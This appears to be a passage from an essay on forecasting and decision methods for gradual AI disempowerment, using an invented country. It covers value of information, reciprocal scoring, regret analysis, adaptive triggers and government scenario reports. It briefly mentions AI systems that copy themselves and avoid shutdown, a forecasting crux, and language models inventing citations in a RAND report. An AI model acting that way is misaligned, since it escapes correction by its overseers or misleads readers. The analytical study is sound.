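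A separate team turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions, so the interviewees did not have to write any. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each question, and later spent around 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist of 13.

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information (VOI), which is how far the answer to one question is expected to shift belief about another. If U is the ultimate outcome and c is the indicator, then

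VOI = P(c) · KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) · KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a yes-or-no outcome,

KL(p ‖ q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart. An indicator therefore scores well if it would change the forecast a lot and has a reasonable chance of happening. Someone who is already nearly certain about U has little to learn, so the researchers also divide VOI by the highest value it could have for that person, −P(U) · ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) · ln(1 − P(U)). The result is the percentage of a forecaster's uncertainty that the answer should remove, on average.

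Suppose an official in the invented country gives the disempowered end state a 10 percent chance. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that ministries will dismiss their last backup staff by 2031, and that the dismissals would raise her forecast to 30 percent. The cases in which the staff are dismissed then account for 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 of her 10 percentage points. The other 4 must come from the 80 percent of cases in which the staff stay, so to be consistent she must lower her forecast to 0.04/0.8, or 5 percent, if they stay.

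The VOI in this example is about 0.044 out of a possible 0.325, so the indicator should remove about 14 percent of her uncertainty. Dismissal can raise her forecast to 50 percent at most, because at that level it would account for all 10 points and leave no chance of disempowerment without a dismissal. A higher figure would be contradictory. Forecasters in the study often broke this rule at first, an error McCaslin and colleagues recognise as the conjunction fallacy, and the survey prompted them to revise their answers.

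### A question about administrative disempowerment

One question in the set came close to the subject of gradual disempowerment. An expert had imagined a "warning shot" in which AI shuts many people out of control over their own lives in some administrative area, as if they were on a blacklist, and the response is inadequate. The question that the team wrote resolves "yes" if AI systems do any of the following in a single country by 2030:

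- keep at least 1 percent of the population from all or a non-trivial part of their financial assets for a year or more, or keep domestic account holders from assets worth at least 0.5 percent of GDP for as long;
- prevent at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election;
- restrict the movement of more than 3 percent of residents for at least three months;
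- restrict access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for more than 10 percent of the population for at least three months;
- legally restrict more than 5 percent of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for at least a year.

The superforecasters gave this question an average score of 3.55 percent of the maximum value of information (VOI), the highest of any question that resolves by 2030. It also ranked first among those questions in a smaller survey of concerned experts, with 1.26 percent.

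The 3.55 percent comes mostly from one person. This forecaster gave the event only a 0.5 percent chance, but said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent. That is 25 percent of the maximum under the formula. Without this answer, the average falls to about half a percent. The other seven gave the event an 18 percent chance on average, but hardly changed their forecasts of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues kept the outlier because an unusual opinion in a tiny sample may represent a real faction in a larger group. That is reasonable, but it makes the ranking fragile. They also found no statistically significant difference between any two questions on the shortlist.

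The question's wording also has problems. McCaslin and colleagues cite as a reference point the nearly 800,000 accounts that British banks froze in 2019/2020 for reasons linked to financial crime. If each account had belonged to a different person, that would have been over 1 percent of the population. So if the accounts stayed frozen for a year, fraud-detection software could come close to meeting the question's conditions without anyone losing influence over the state. The final text also dropped the expert's condition that the response be inadequate. Like the severity scale that Saeri and colleagues used, the question doesn't clearly account for a country whose elections are free but can't change anything.

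Another question on the shortlist, about slow institutional decline, resolves "yes" if, by 2050, charitable donations in the United States fall dramatically, corruption rises dramatically in the United States or Europe, or autocracy increases dramatically worldwide. It scored 0.26 percent with the superforecasters and 0.25 percent with the experts, who ranked it last among the 2050–2070 questions. But these scores measure how informative institutional decline is about *extinction*. If the ultimate question had been whether people would keep their influence, a rise in autocracy might have been one of the best indicators. Studying gradual disempowerment would require repeating the exercise with a different ultimate question, after first setting thresholds for resolving that question.

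The interviews may also have favoured sudden events. McCaslin and colleagues noticed that interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely developments rather than more likely but duller ones, and thought their technique might have encouraged this.

They report that, among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting platforms. The comparison somewhat favours their questions, because many had been shortlisted for scoring well in the first round, partly with the same superforecasters, whereas the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. Platforms also don't try to maximise VOI. Still, the result is good evidence that a question's popularity is a poor guide to whether it is worth asking.

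A bigger worry is that people may not be able to predict their own changes of mind. Between July 2023 and the following spring, before any of the 2030 questions had reached its date, one superforecaster raised the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and another from 1 to 4.2 percent, while five others did not change theirs. Both increases were roughly fourfold, which is larger than the average change the group had expected from most of the shortlisted events, so factors left out of the tree may have mattered more than those in it.

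### Why near-term questions settle so little

The same institute tried to find questions whose answers would bring opponents closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants had very different views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. All 11 in the "concerned" group were domain experts, and nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023, they read, argued and looked for cruxes, questions that would usually resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

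The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Many participants did not attribute these changes to the arguments. In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute says that one of the top near-term cruxes should close about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Near-term economic effects, a common subject of argument, were weak cruxes.

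Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), a survey of 29 scholars from 13 such projects, found that the projects usually led to a deeper understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner. The survey covered only people who had completed a collaboration, so it leaves out projects that collapsed.

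There is also a mathematical reason to expect small effects. Suppose a pessimist gives the invented country's disempowerment a 20 percent chance and an optimist gives it 2 percent. If they agree on the probability of an indicator, learning the answer won't, on average, bring them closer. Each person's possible new forecasts must average out to the present one, as the official's did, so the difference between them must average 18 points, and if one answer narrows the gap, the other must widen it.

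The gap between the pessimist's and the optimist's forecasts can shrink on average only if the two disagree about the indicator. Suppose the pessimist gives an 80 percent chance that ministries will dismiss their backup staff by 2031, and the optimist gives 20 percent. If the staff go, the pessimist moves to 24 percent and the optimist to 6, so the gap is still 18 points. If the staff stay, the pessimist moves to 4 percent and the optimist to 1, so the gap is only 3. Weighted by each person's own probabilities, these figures average to their starting forecasts of 20 and 2 percent. This is a good crux because the pessimist has predicted something that could visibly fail to happen.

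Slow risks rarely offer such cruxes. A pessimist and an optimist who both accept the delegation model will make almost the same forecast for 2031, even if they disagree about where delegation ends, so the result can't bring them closer together. A calm 2031 therefore shouldn't count in the optimist's favor. It would be more useful to ask about pushback, where they differ, such as how many of the offices that automated their work before 2029 will have hired clerks back by 2031. The two might forecast different numbers, though both would be small.

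The collaboration found this kind of disagreement about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future, an outcome close to disempowerment, was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups were much closer on the probability of severe harm from AI, including extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, over the next thousand years. The concerned group's median was 40 percent and the sceptics' was 30 percent. A question that resolves in 2030 can do little to settle whether AI will displace humans around 2045 or centuries later.

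### Measuring influence instead of adoption

Forecasting questions are easier to write when somebody already publishes the relevant figures. Kulveit and colleagues suggested tracking AI's share of national output and of corporate decisions. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard about gradual disempowerment, collects metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society alongside recent news. Governments could eventually use such data to decide when to change policy.

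The most important objection is that adoption can empower people. A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, gives the example of programmers who use AI to write all their code. They may be getting more done on their own terms, which many people would see as good. In the invented country, a claimant might use AI to write an appeal she could never have written alone. On an adoption chart, she and the ministry that rejected her claim would both count as AI users.

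The post suggests adding evidence about how people use AI, including interviews and reports of whether they feel disempowered. It also suggests checking whether people can predict what a system will do, since having many options gives them little power if they don't know what each one does.

The post's most practical idea is to test for rubber-stamping, in which people approve whatever the AI recommends. An auditor in the invented country could slip 100 wrong recommendations into benefit officials' ordinary work each year. If the officials catch 80 in 2026 and 15 in 2035, their approval has become a formality. This test avoids the problem with the appeals question because the auditor knows which recommendations are wrong, however accurate the AI is otherwise. A commenter on the post points out that such tests would miss cases where officials spot an error but do nothing for fear of liability,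 or where their department responds too slowly. The auditor should therefore record whether the claimant gets the money as well as whether someone notices the mistake.

An analyst still has to decide which of many possible indicators to watch. In *Artificial Canaries*, a chapter first published in 2021, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose asking experts for milestones on the way to some major change, then having them draw arrows to show which milestones depend on which. Milestones that many others depend on become "canaries", or early warnings. One of their two illustrations is harm to political systems from language models. They want warnings to come early enough for the public to debate what it wants, which suits a risk that consists of people losing their say. However, the choice of canaries depends on the arrows being right, and, as with causal loop diagrams, it is easy to draw a believable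 arrow in the wrong direction.

The loss of backup staff would be an obvious early warning sign for the invented country, because all three routes in the backcast depended on having none. Unlike a rise in AI's share of decisions, this loss is hard to mistake for progress. A ministry may use AI for everything and still keep people who could take over.

### Scoring forecasts that never resolve

Some questions can't be scored even with better indicators. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the invented country had adopted a different law. Most forecasters who are asked about 2100 will die before their answers can be scored, so they have little reason to work hard on them.

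In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing forecasters with strong track records into two separate groups. Each forecaster tries to predict the other group's median forecast, and those who come closest win prizes. If everyone expects the other group to research the question honestly, each forecaster's best strategy is to do the same.

Forecasters rewarded for matching each other could also all settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, with a prize if all three match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and once they match, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and expect it to lead all three to the same figure, they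 can win only by doing it too.

The scheme can still discourage honesty, because a forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't will score worse by using it. Karger and colleagues propose large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. Shared bias is harder to deal with. Suppose both teams in the invented country assume courts always restrain governments. They will predict each other very well, and win their prizes, whether or not the assumption is true. Karger and colleagues rely on good track records to prevent this, but nobody has a track record on disempowerment.

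The main experiment used questions that did resolve. In early June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group competed for prizes based on the actual results. A second competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a third had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, the group scored on actual results did slightly better than the group matching the panel.

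Predicting what good forecasters will say can produce forecasts about as good as predicting events directly, at least over four weeks. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing to match the actual results. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when two groups predict each other and both know they will never learn the outcome, as with questions about 2100.

A second study came closer to that. Two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 American policies, or bundles of policies, would affect COVID-19 deaths. Karger and colleagues asked them to suppose each policy began immediately. Without that instruction, a forecaster might expect more deaths under a mask mandate simply because governments impose mandates when deaths are rising. An official who asks how a law on backup staff would affect disempowerment should take the same precaution,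 since parliament is most likely to pass such a law when the danger is already great. The teams converged, and Karger and colleagues judge that their recommendations held up in hindsight. But the prizes rewarded convergence, so convergence alone is weak evidence of accuracy.

The alternative is to score people on a proxy outcome, an earlier event that is supposed to indicate the later one. Forecasters of disempowerment in 2045 could be scored on questions about backup staff and appeals in 2031. This rewards accuracy about real events, but it tests only half of a conditional tree, because someone may forecast the 2031 events perfectly and be quite wrong about what they mean for 2045. Forecasts also become less accurate over longer periods. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which experts beat simple extrapolation on some questions over 25 years, but did far worse than they had over periods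 of up to two years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue for methods such as reciprocal scoring but acknowledge that the gains may extend only one to five years ahead.

The conditional trees can be partly tested in 2030, when their first questions start to resolve. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants for new forecasts of extinction and comparing these with the forecasts they had said they would make. This would show whether the participants knew what would change their minds, but not whether their forecasts are right.

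## Choosing policies without agreed probabilities

The invented country's parliament may have to decide whether to restrict AI in the ministries before any of these forecasts can be scored. Its advisers disagree about how fast AI will replace officials and whether anyone will resist. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would need a probability for each possible future. Robust decision making (RDM) lets analysts compare policies without first agreeing on those probabilities.

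### Robust decision making step by step

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, describe RDM as a loop that begins with framing the choice. Analysts list the uncertainties that decision-makers can't control (X), the policies or "levers" they could use (L), the relationships that connect actions to outcomes (R), and the measures for judging those outcomes (M). In the invented country, the uncertainties are how fast AI replaces officials and whether an opposition organises. The levers are three policies:

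- *Waiting*: the government does nothing until harm is obvious.
- *Sign-off rules now*: an official must approve every AI decision before it takes effect.
- *Monitor-and-switch*: the government tracks how many capable officials remain and brings in the sign-off rules if the number falls too far.

The delegation equation could supply the relationships. The measure could be a score out of 100 that reflects both the quality of public services and citizens' ability to overrule the AI systems behind them.

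Next, a computer runs each policy through hundreds to millions of futures. Combining 100 values for the speed of delegation with 100 for the strength of pushback would give 10,000 futures per policy. Analysts need to vary the factors together. Convergence Analysis describes a study in which Hua and Belfield examined whether European competition law would work under different paths of AI development. Their factors had 486 combinations, too many to assess by hand, so they mostly considered one factor at a time. In the invented country, that approach could hide how much more dangerous fast substitution is without an opposition.

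The analysts then pick a policy that looks good and search for futures in which it does badly. If they find some, they revise the policy and search again. Lempert and colleagues demonstrated this on a century of economic growth and pollution. A policy of slightly speeding up the shift to cleaner production did almost as well as the best alternative in three well-known scenarios. A wider search found many futures in which it failed by measures that gave weight to the environment or to poorer countries. No fixed speed-up worked in every future, so the researchers tried policies that adjusted to milestones, but these also failed in some futures. Finally, they added a "safety valve", which *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes as a way to keep emissions cuts from becoming too expensive. The resulting policy failed in almost none of the futures, and the researchers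 stopped there, though they could have kept revising it.

Their computer model was very simple. It left out education and scientific research, for example, so they could not test policies that invested in either. They argue that more detail would have let them compare more policies but would not have made the distant future predictable.

### Regret

To compare policies across futures, Lempert and colleagues use regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best available policy in the same future. For policy j in future f,

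Regret(j, f) = highest score of any policy in f − score of j in f

The table applies this to three futures for the invented country. Each cell gives an invented score, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | Slow substitution | Fast, with opposition | Fast, without opposition | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 90 (0) | 60 (10) | 10 (50) | 50 |
| Sign-off rules now | 60 (30) | 65 (5) | 60 (0) | 30 |
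| Monitor-and-switch | 80 (10) | 70 (0) | 50 (10) | 10 |

Waiting is best if substitution is slow, because services stay cheap and officials have time to adjust, but it is disastrous if substitution is fast and nobody resists. The sign-off rules protect citizens in every future but make services slower, which is a waste if the danger never comes. Monitor-and-switch is best in only one future, but it is never more than 10 points behind the best policy, so its maximum regret is the smallest.

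A minister who cared only about the worst outcome would choose the rules, because their lowest score is 60 and monitor-and-switch could score 50. A minister who wanted to minimise regret would choose monitor-and-switch, because the rules score 30 points below the best option if substitution is slow. A government that could not survive a score of 50 should look at the worst outcome, while one that will have to justify its choice afterwards may care more about regret.

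The result depends on switching in time. If the government acts too late in the third future, the score of 50 might become 15. Monitor-and-switch then has a largest regret of 45, and the sign-off rules become the best choice with 30. Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off a hard choice. A ministry that publishes a chart every year but has no law ready is putting off the choice.

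### Signposts, triggers and lead times

An adaptive policy pathway is a way to plan a switch between policies in advance. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) set out ten steps for designing one, from defining success to monitoring the finished plan. A policy reaches its *tipping point* when it stops meeting the plan's objectives, and they call the date when this happens its "sell-by date". A *signpost* is something the government tracks to see whether the plan is still working. A *trigger* is the signpost value at which the government takes an action agreed beforehand. Most actions have a *lead time* before they take effect, so the trigger has to come well before the tipping point.

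Haasnoot and colleagues illustrated this with the water supply of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. The plan would succeed if there were no floods for a century, water ran short no more than about once in ten years, and nature was not harmed. They estimated that current policy would be good enough for about 30 years. Raising the water level of the IJsselmeer, a large lake, by 10 centimetres would extend this to between 2050 and 2060, and raising it by 60 centimetres to between 2070 and 2090. A rise of 1.1 metres would be enough until after 2100, but it would be expensive, and for now the government only had to keep it possible, for instance by controlling building outside the dikes. The researchers drew the options like an underground map, with stations where planners could change lines.

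The sell-by dates came partly from expert judgement, and newer model results suggested that current policy might last about 50 years instead of 30. Haasnoot and colleagues think a roughly correct date is enough, because planners can revise it as they learn more.

In the invented country, suppose the sign-off rules work only if ministries still have at least 40 percent of the experienced caseworkers they had in 2026. With fewer, the remaining officials would approve whatever the AI recommended. Parliament needs three years to pass the rules, ministries need two more to prepare, and staff figures come out a year late. The trigger therefore has to allow for six years of losses:

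trigger = tipping point + yearly loss × (reporting delay + lead time)

If ministries lose 5 percent of their 2026 staff each year, the trigger should be 40 + 5 × 6, or 70 percent. If they lose 8 percent a year, it should be 88 percent. A government that set the trigger at 70 percent and then faced the faster decline would have only 22 percent of its 2026 caseworkers left when the rules took effect, which could reduce the score from 50 to 15.

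The government could set the trigger at 88 percent to be safe, but it might then bring in the rules when substitution was slow and they weren't needed. Suppose this reduced the score in the slow future from 80 to 65. The largest regret would be 25, still lower than the 30 from introducing the rules immediately, so a few false alarms are worth accepting. A better solution is to shorten the lead time from six years to three by having parliament pass the law now and leave it dormant until the trigger is reached. Even with the faster decline, a trigger of 64 percent would then be early enough.

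Some signposts are much easier to read than others. Haasnoot and colleagues point out that peak river flows vary so much from year to year that a change in climate is hard to detect in them, whereas sea level and land use change gradually. Similarly, the number of caseworkers tends to change gradually, while the number of strikes varies more from year to year. Haasnoot and colleagues also found that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, which makes it difficult to tell when a policy has failed. A target such as "citizens should keep their influence" has this problem because it sets no tipping point at which the policy would count as failing.

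According to *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, planners have used RDM, adaptive pathways and related methods most often in water management. Water managers can measure the level of a lake and have physical models of how it will respond to a drought. Analysts of gradual disempowerment have no model of comparable quality, so experience in water management is only weak evidence that the methods will work on that problem.

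### Uses in AI policy

RAND's 2026 report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines mainly as AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models drafted most of the report, while researchers directed, checked and revised the work. The researchers say they found citations to papers that did not exist and claims that overstated their sources' confidence. They corrected these and rechecked every reference before publication.

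The review recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and RAND's researchers think governments should prepare for early AGI in the same way. They recommend investments that would help whenever AGI arrives, such as staff who can evaluate AI systems. They also propose triggers for reassessing a plan. For example, planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far off if AI systems can complete weeks-long software projects on their own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research.

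These triggers start a discussion, while those in an adaptive pathway start an action the government has already chosen. The review expresses caution about automatic "trip wires" because the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. It notes that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to last for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. But this history also supports automatic triggers, since governments may have failed to respond to those milestones partly because they had not agreed what to do about them. An automatic response makes most sense when the measure is clear and the remedy is known, as with the caseworkers. It makes less sense for a general advance in AI, which could call for many different policies.

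The review's indicators cover AI's abilities, investment in computing, and economic effects, but not whether people can still overrule the systems they use. Its advice on jobs is more relevant to slow risks. Governments can wait for signs of displacement before acting, but they need to build retraining programmes and benefit systems years earlier because these also have long lead times.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply the principles of RDM more directly. They ask what a government would need to be able to do in 28 scenarios involving loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats or cyberattacks. They list 65 capabilities, such as containing an AI system already in use. For each scenario, raters judge whether a capability would be relevant, whether the government could use it without special preparation,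 and whether anything could replace it. They also rate how effective it would be and what harm it might do to others.

The researchers could then rank capabilities by different rules. One rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing much harm, and another counts only those that would change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. If this held up, a government could start preparing before settling its attitude to risk. But under the second rule, mobilising institutions fell sharply and containing AI systems in use came top. The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, and Mengesha and colleagues describe the results as illustrative.

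The study is also less suited to gradual disempowerment than to sudden crises. Where possible, the researchers chose scenarios with clear trigger events or tangible harms, which leaves out most slow losses of influence. In one scenario about concentration of power, they rated none of the capabilities as indispensable. They suggest that their list may be missing a capability, or that the problem does not call for emergency response. Their method identifies what a government should be able to do, but not when it should start investing.

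### Who chooses the futures and the scores

The comparison of the three policies depends on nine invented numbers. If the analyst leaves out the third future, waiting and monitor-and-switch tie, each with a largest regret of 10. A government that prefers to wait could therefore get a more convenient result by declaring that future implausible.

Adding a policy that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose someone proposes banning AI from the ministries, and the ban would score 20, 40 and 95 in the three futures. Its largest regret is 70, so it loses. But it raises the best score in the third future from 60 to 95. The largest regret then rises to 45 for monitor-and-switch but only to 35 for the sign-off rules. The sign-off rules now win, although the scores of the original three policies haven't changed.

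The choice of futures can bias a much larger study too. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios in an American emergency planning exercise were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. They tried to avoid this by choosing three contrasts for each type of threat in advance, such as intended or unintended harm, and looking for scenarios in every combination. But they acknowledge that another team would have chosen different contrasts, and that when every scenario has equal weight, what counts as important depends on the mix of scenarios in the collection.

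Defenders of RDM reply that every policy analysis depends on its assumptions, and that RDM at least makes people challenge them. Lempert and colleagues advise including doubtful futures at first, because omitting an important one does more damage than including an impossible one, which analysts can remove later. Opposing groups could each add futures, as they could add factors to a cross-impact balance, and supply their own scores. The analyst can also report how wrong a score would have to be to change the result. In the original table, if only one of monitor-and-switch's scores changes, the policy keeps its lead as long as that score stays above 60 in the first future, 35 in the second or 30 in the third.

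This reply is good but incomplete. In the pollution study, three scenarios made a policy look safe, and only the wider search exposed its weaknesses. The table for the invented country also has just three futures. A wider search would need a model that could produce unwelcome futures, and existing models of delegation are too simple for their scores to be reliable. For now, analysts can use RDM to find out which assumptions a policy depends on, but they shouldn't call the policy robust after testing it on a handful of futures.

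### What one would have to believe

Regret also doesn't depend on how likely each future is. The third future determines the largest regret of waiting whether its probability is 50 percent or one in a million. The statistician L. J. Savage, whose work on regret Lempert and colleagues draw on, pointed out that minimising the largest regret can give far too much weight to very unlikely disasters, and that one person's view can count as much as a view held by everyone else in the group.

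Lempert and colleagues answer that they don't apply the rule mechanically. They look for policies with small regret across many futures, then describe the futures in which the chosen policy fails. They bring in probabilities only after that, by asking how likely those futures would have to be for another policy to be better.

Suppose everyone in the invented country gives the second future a 10 percent chance. If the third has a probability p, the first has 0.9 − p, and the expected scores are:

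- Waiting: 90(0.9 − p) + 60(0.1) + 10p = 87 − 80p
- Monitor-and-switch: 80(0.9 − p) + 70(0.1) + 50p = 79 − 30p

Waiting has the higher expected score only if p is below 16 percent. The sign-off rules have an expected score of 60.5 whatever p is, so they beat monitor-and-switch only if p is above about 62 percent. Two ministers who put the chance of the third future at 20 percent and 60 percent can therefore agree on monitor-and-switch. A minister who wants to wait has to argue that the chance is below 16 percent, which is a much narrower dispute than one about the future of AI.

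This calculation also guards against excessive caution. The RAND review warns that people can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe, while the downsides, such as research that never gets done, are easy to overlook. On these scores, someone who thinks the third future has a 2 percent chance would be right to reject monitor-and-switch, however bad that future looks.

Probabilities still matter, as Convergence Analysis argued about strategies that work in only some scenarios, but RDM reduces how precise they need to be. The range from 16 to 62 percent, however, depends on the trigger working. If the government acts too late and monitor-and-switch scores 15 in the third future, its expected score becomes 79 − 65p. Waiting is then best up to about 33 percent and the rules are best above that, so monitor-and-switch is never best.

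### When nobody can act on the trigger

Unlike dikes, AI suppliers can lobby against measures that affect them. In the invented country, the loss of influence that the trigger is meant to detect could also weaken the parliament that has to respond. By the time staff numbers fall to 70 percent, the suppliers may be rich enough to get the threshold lowered, or the ministry may rely on their software to count its staff. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to gain the motive and the means to influence the state in this way. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that every plan has to fit into a political process, which they call a source of deep uncertainty.

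The analyst can still calculate how reliable the trigger needs to be. If it works with probability t, the expected score of monitor-and-switch in the third future is 50t + 15(1 − t). Monitor-and-switch needs a score of 30 to match the rules on largest regret, and it exceeds that only if t is more than about 43 percent. If nobody can agree on t, it is safer to treat a failed trigger as a separate future. Monitor-and-switch then has a largest regret of 45, which is higher than that of the rules.

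Defenders of adaptive policies can reply that governments should protect the trigger while they still have the power to do so. Lempert and colleagues observe that democracies can correct their mistakes only because constitutions bar the current government from certain acts, such as silencing minorities or ignoring elections. Parliament could similarly require more than a simple majority to change the threshold, give an independent auditor access to staff records, and let any citizen sue if the rules don't take effect. These measures would make the trigger harder to disable, but they would still depend on the government obeying the courts.

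Monitor-and-switch therefore works only while parliament can still impose rules on the AI suppliers. Parliament may lose that power before staff numbers reach the trigger, and the loss is much harder to see coming. One precaution is to reverse the default, so that the sign-off rules take effect in 2035 unless parliament votes to postpone them. The suppliers would then have to win a public vote in parliament to stop the rules, whereas under an ordinary trigger they could stop them just by causing delay.

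## How governments and institutes write AI futures

Governments, international organisations and think tanks now publish sets of AI scenarios, most set around 2030, that parliaments can use to test a policy against several futures. The scenarios cover AI's abilities, its safety and the rivalry between the United States and China in some detail. When they mention people losing influence over the economy or the state, it is usually as a consequence of something else.

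The United Kingdom's Government Office for Science has published two sets of AI scenarios. Officials developed the first, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, in 2023 and published it in April 2025. It contained five scenarios and findings on what the public thought of them. In June 2026 the office published a successor, *AI Scenarios 2030*, with five new or rewritten scenarios.

In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in March 2025. About 30 people attended, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes the five scenarios they discussed. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies,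 in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. They based the scenarios on published research, expert interviews and extrapolated trends. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), each with two possible endings.

| Report | Produced for | Scenarios and horizon | Likelihoods | Loss of human influence |
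|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science (2026) | All British government departments | 5, to 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | Out of scope | In the text of two scenarios and one outlook to 2040 |
| Hobbs and colleagues | OECD governments | 4, with two variants each, to 2030 | None | Not a factor: the scenarios describe what AI can do |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Canadian security officials and other policymakers | 5, to 2030 | No numbers, but some described as unlikely | An implication of one scenario |
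| Özcan and colleagues | Policymakers, on the think tank's own initiative | 5, with two endings each, to about 2029–2032 | Considered and rejected | Background to one scenario |

The OECD paper has the narrowest subject. Hobbs and colleagues rate AI systems on nine kinds of ability, from language to robotics, and ask whether progress will stall, slow, continue or accelerate, all of which they consider plausible. In "Progress Slows", AI systems in 2030 can do well-defined tasks that would take people hours or days. But according to METR figures cited by the Government Office for Science, the best models in February 2026 could already complete software tasks that take people about 12 hours, with a success rate of about 50%. This shows how quickly descriptions of AI's abilities can become outdated, though it doesn't make the scenario obsolete, because software is easier to check than most work.

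### Two axes, four futures

The simplest way to build a set of scenarios is the two-axis method. Planners list the forces that could shape the future and choose two that are very important and very hard to predict. They draw each as an axis with an extreme at either end, cross them, and write a scenario for each of the four quadrants. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* uses AI's progress as one axis and the development of workers' talent as the other.

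In the invented country, the axes could be how fast AI replaces officials and whether an opposition organises. The three futures in the regret table are this grid with the two slow quadrants merged. Four stories are easy to remember, and a minister can see immediately how they differ. But revenue and leverage have no axis, so the writer decides what happens to them in each story. One writer might have citizens lose their leverage in every quadrant and another in none. The four factors form six possible pairs of axes, and only three include leverage.

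The axes should also be independent of each other. Work and revenue would be a poor pair, because the two are closely linked.

Some reports use two axes only to present their results. In the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, readers can sort the scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant developer or several competitors lead it. The think tank built the scenarios from nine yes-or-no factors, which form 512 combinations. It looked at pairs and triplets of factors to remove combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. It then grouped the rest into ten storylines and revised them using comments from 20 experts.

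### From uncertainties to a policy test

The British scenarios also started from more than two factors. In 2023, with help from over 70 experts, the Government Office for Science identified five "critical uncertainties": capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. It gave each one two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. Officials then used morphological analysis to compare the outcomes and remove implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. The experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and officials developed these into full narratives.

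For the 2026 edition, officials separated job displacement from adoption, because how widely firms use AI is a different question from what it does to jobs. They then rated the scenarios from 1 to 5 on the resulting six uncertainties. The ratings are relative to what seems plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for adoption means many people use AI.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
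|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

"Transformation Economy" is the scenario closest to gradual disempowerment. AI agents carry out whole projects, and people keep final approval only of high-level strategic decisions. They override the AI "less and less", which erodes their influence. The security axis measures whether AI obeys people and is secure against misuse. The scenario still scores 4 on it because the AI systems generally do what their operators intend, so the score can stay high while people stop making decisions. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argued that aligning individual systems would not be enough.

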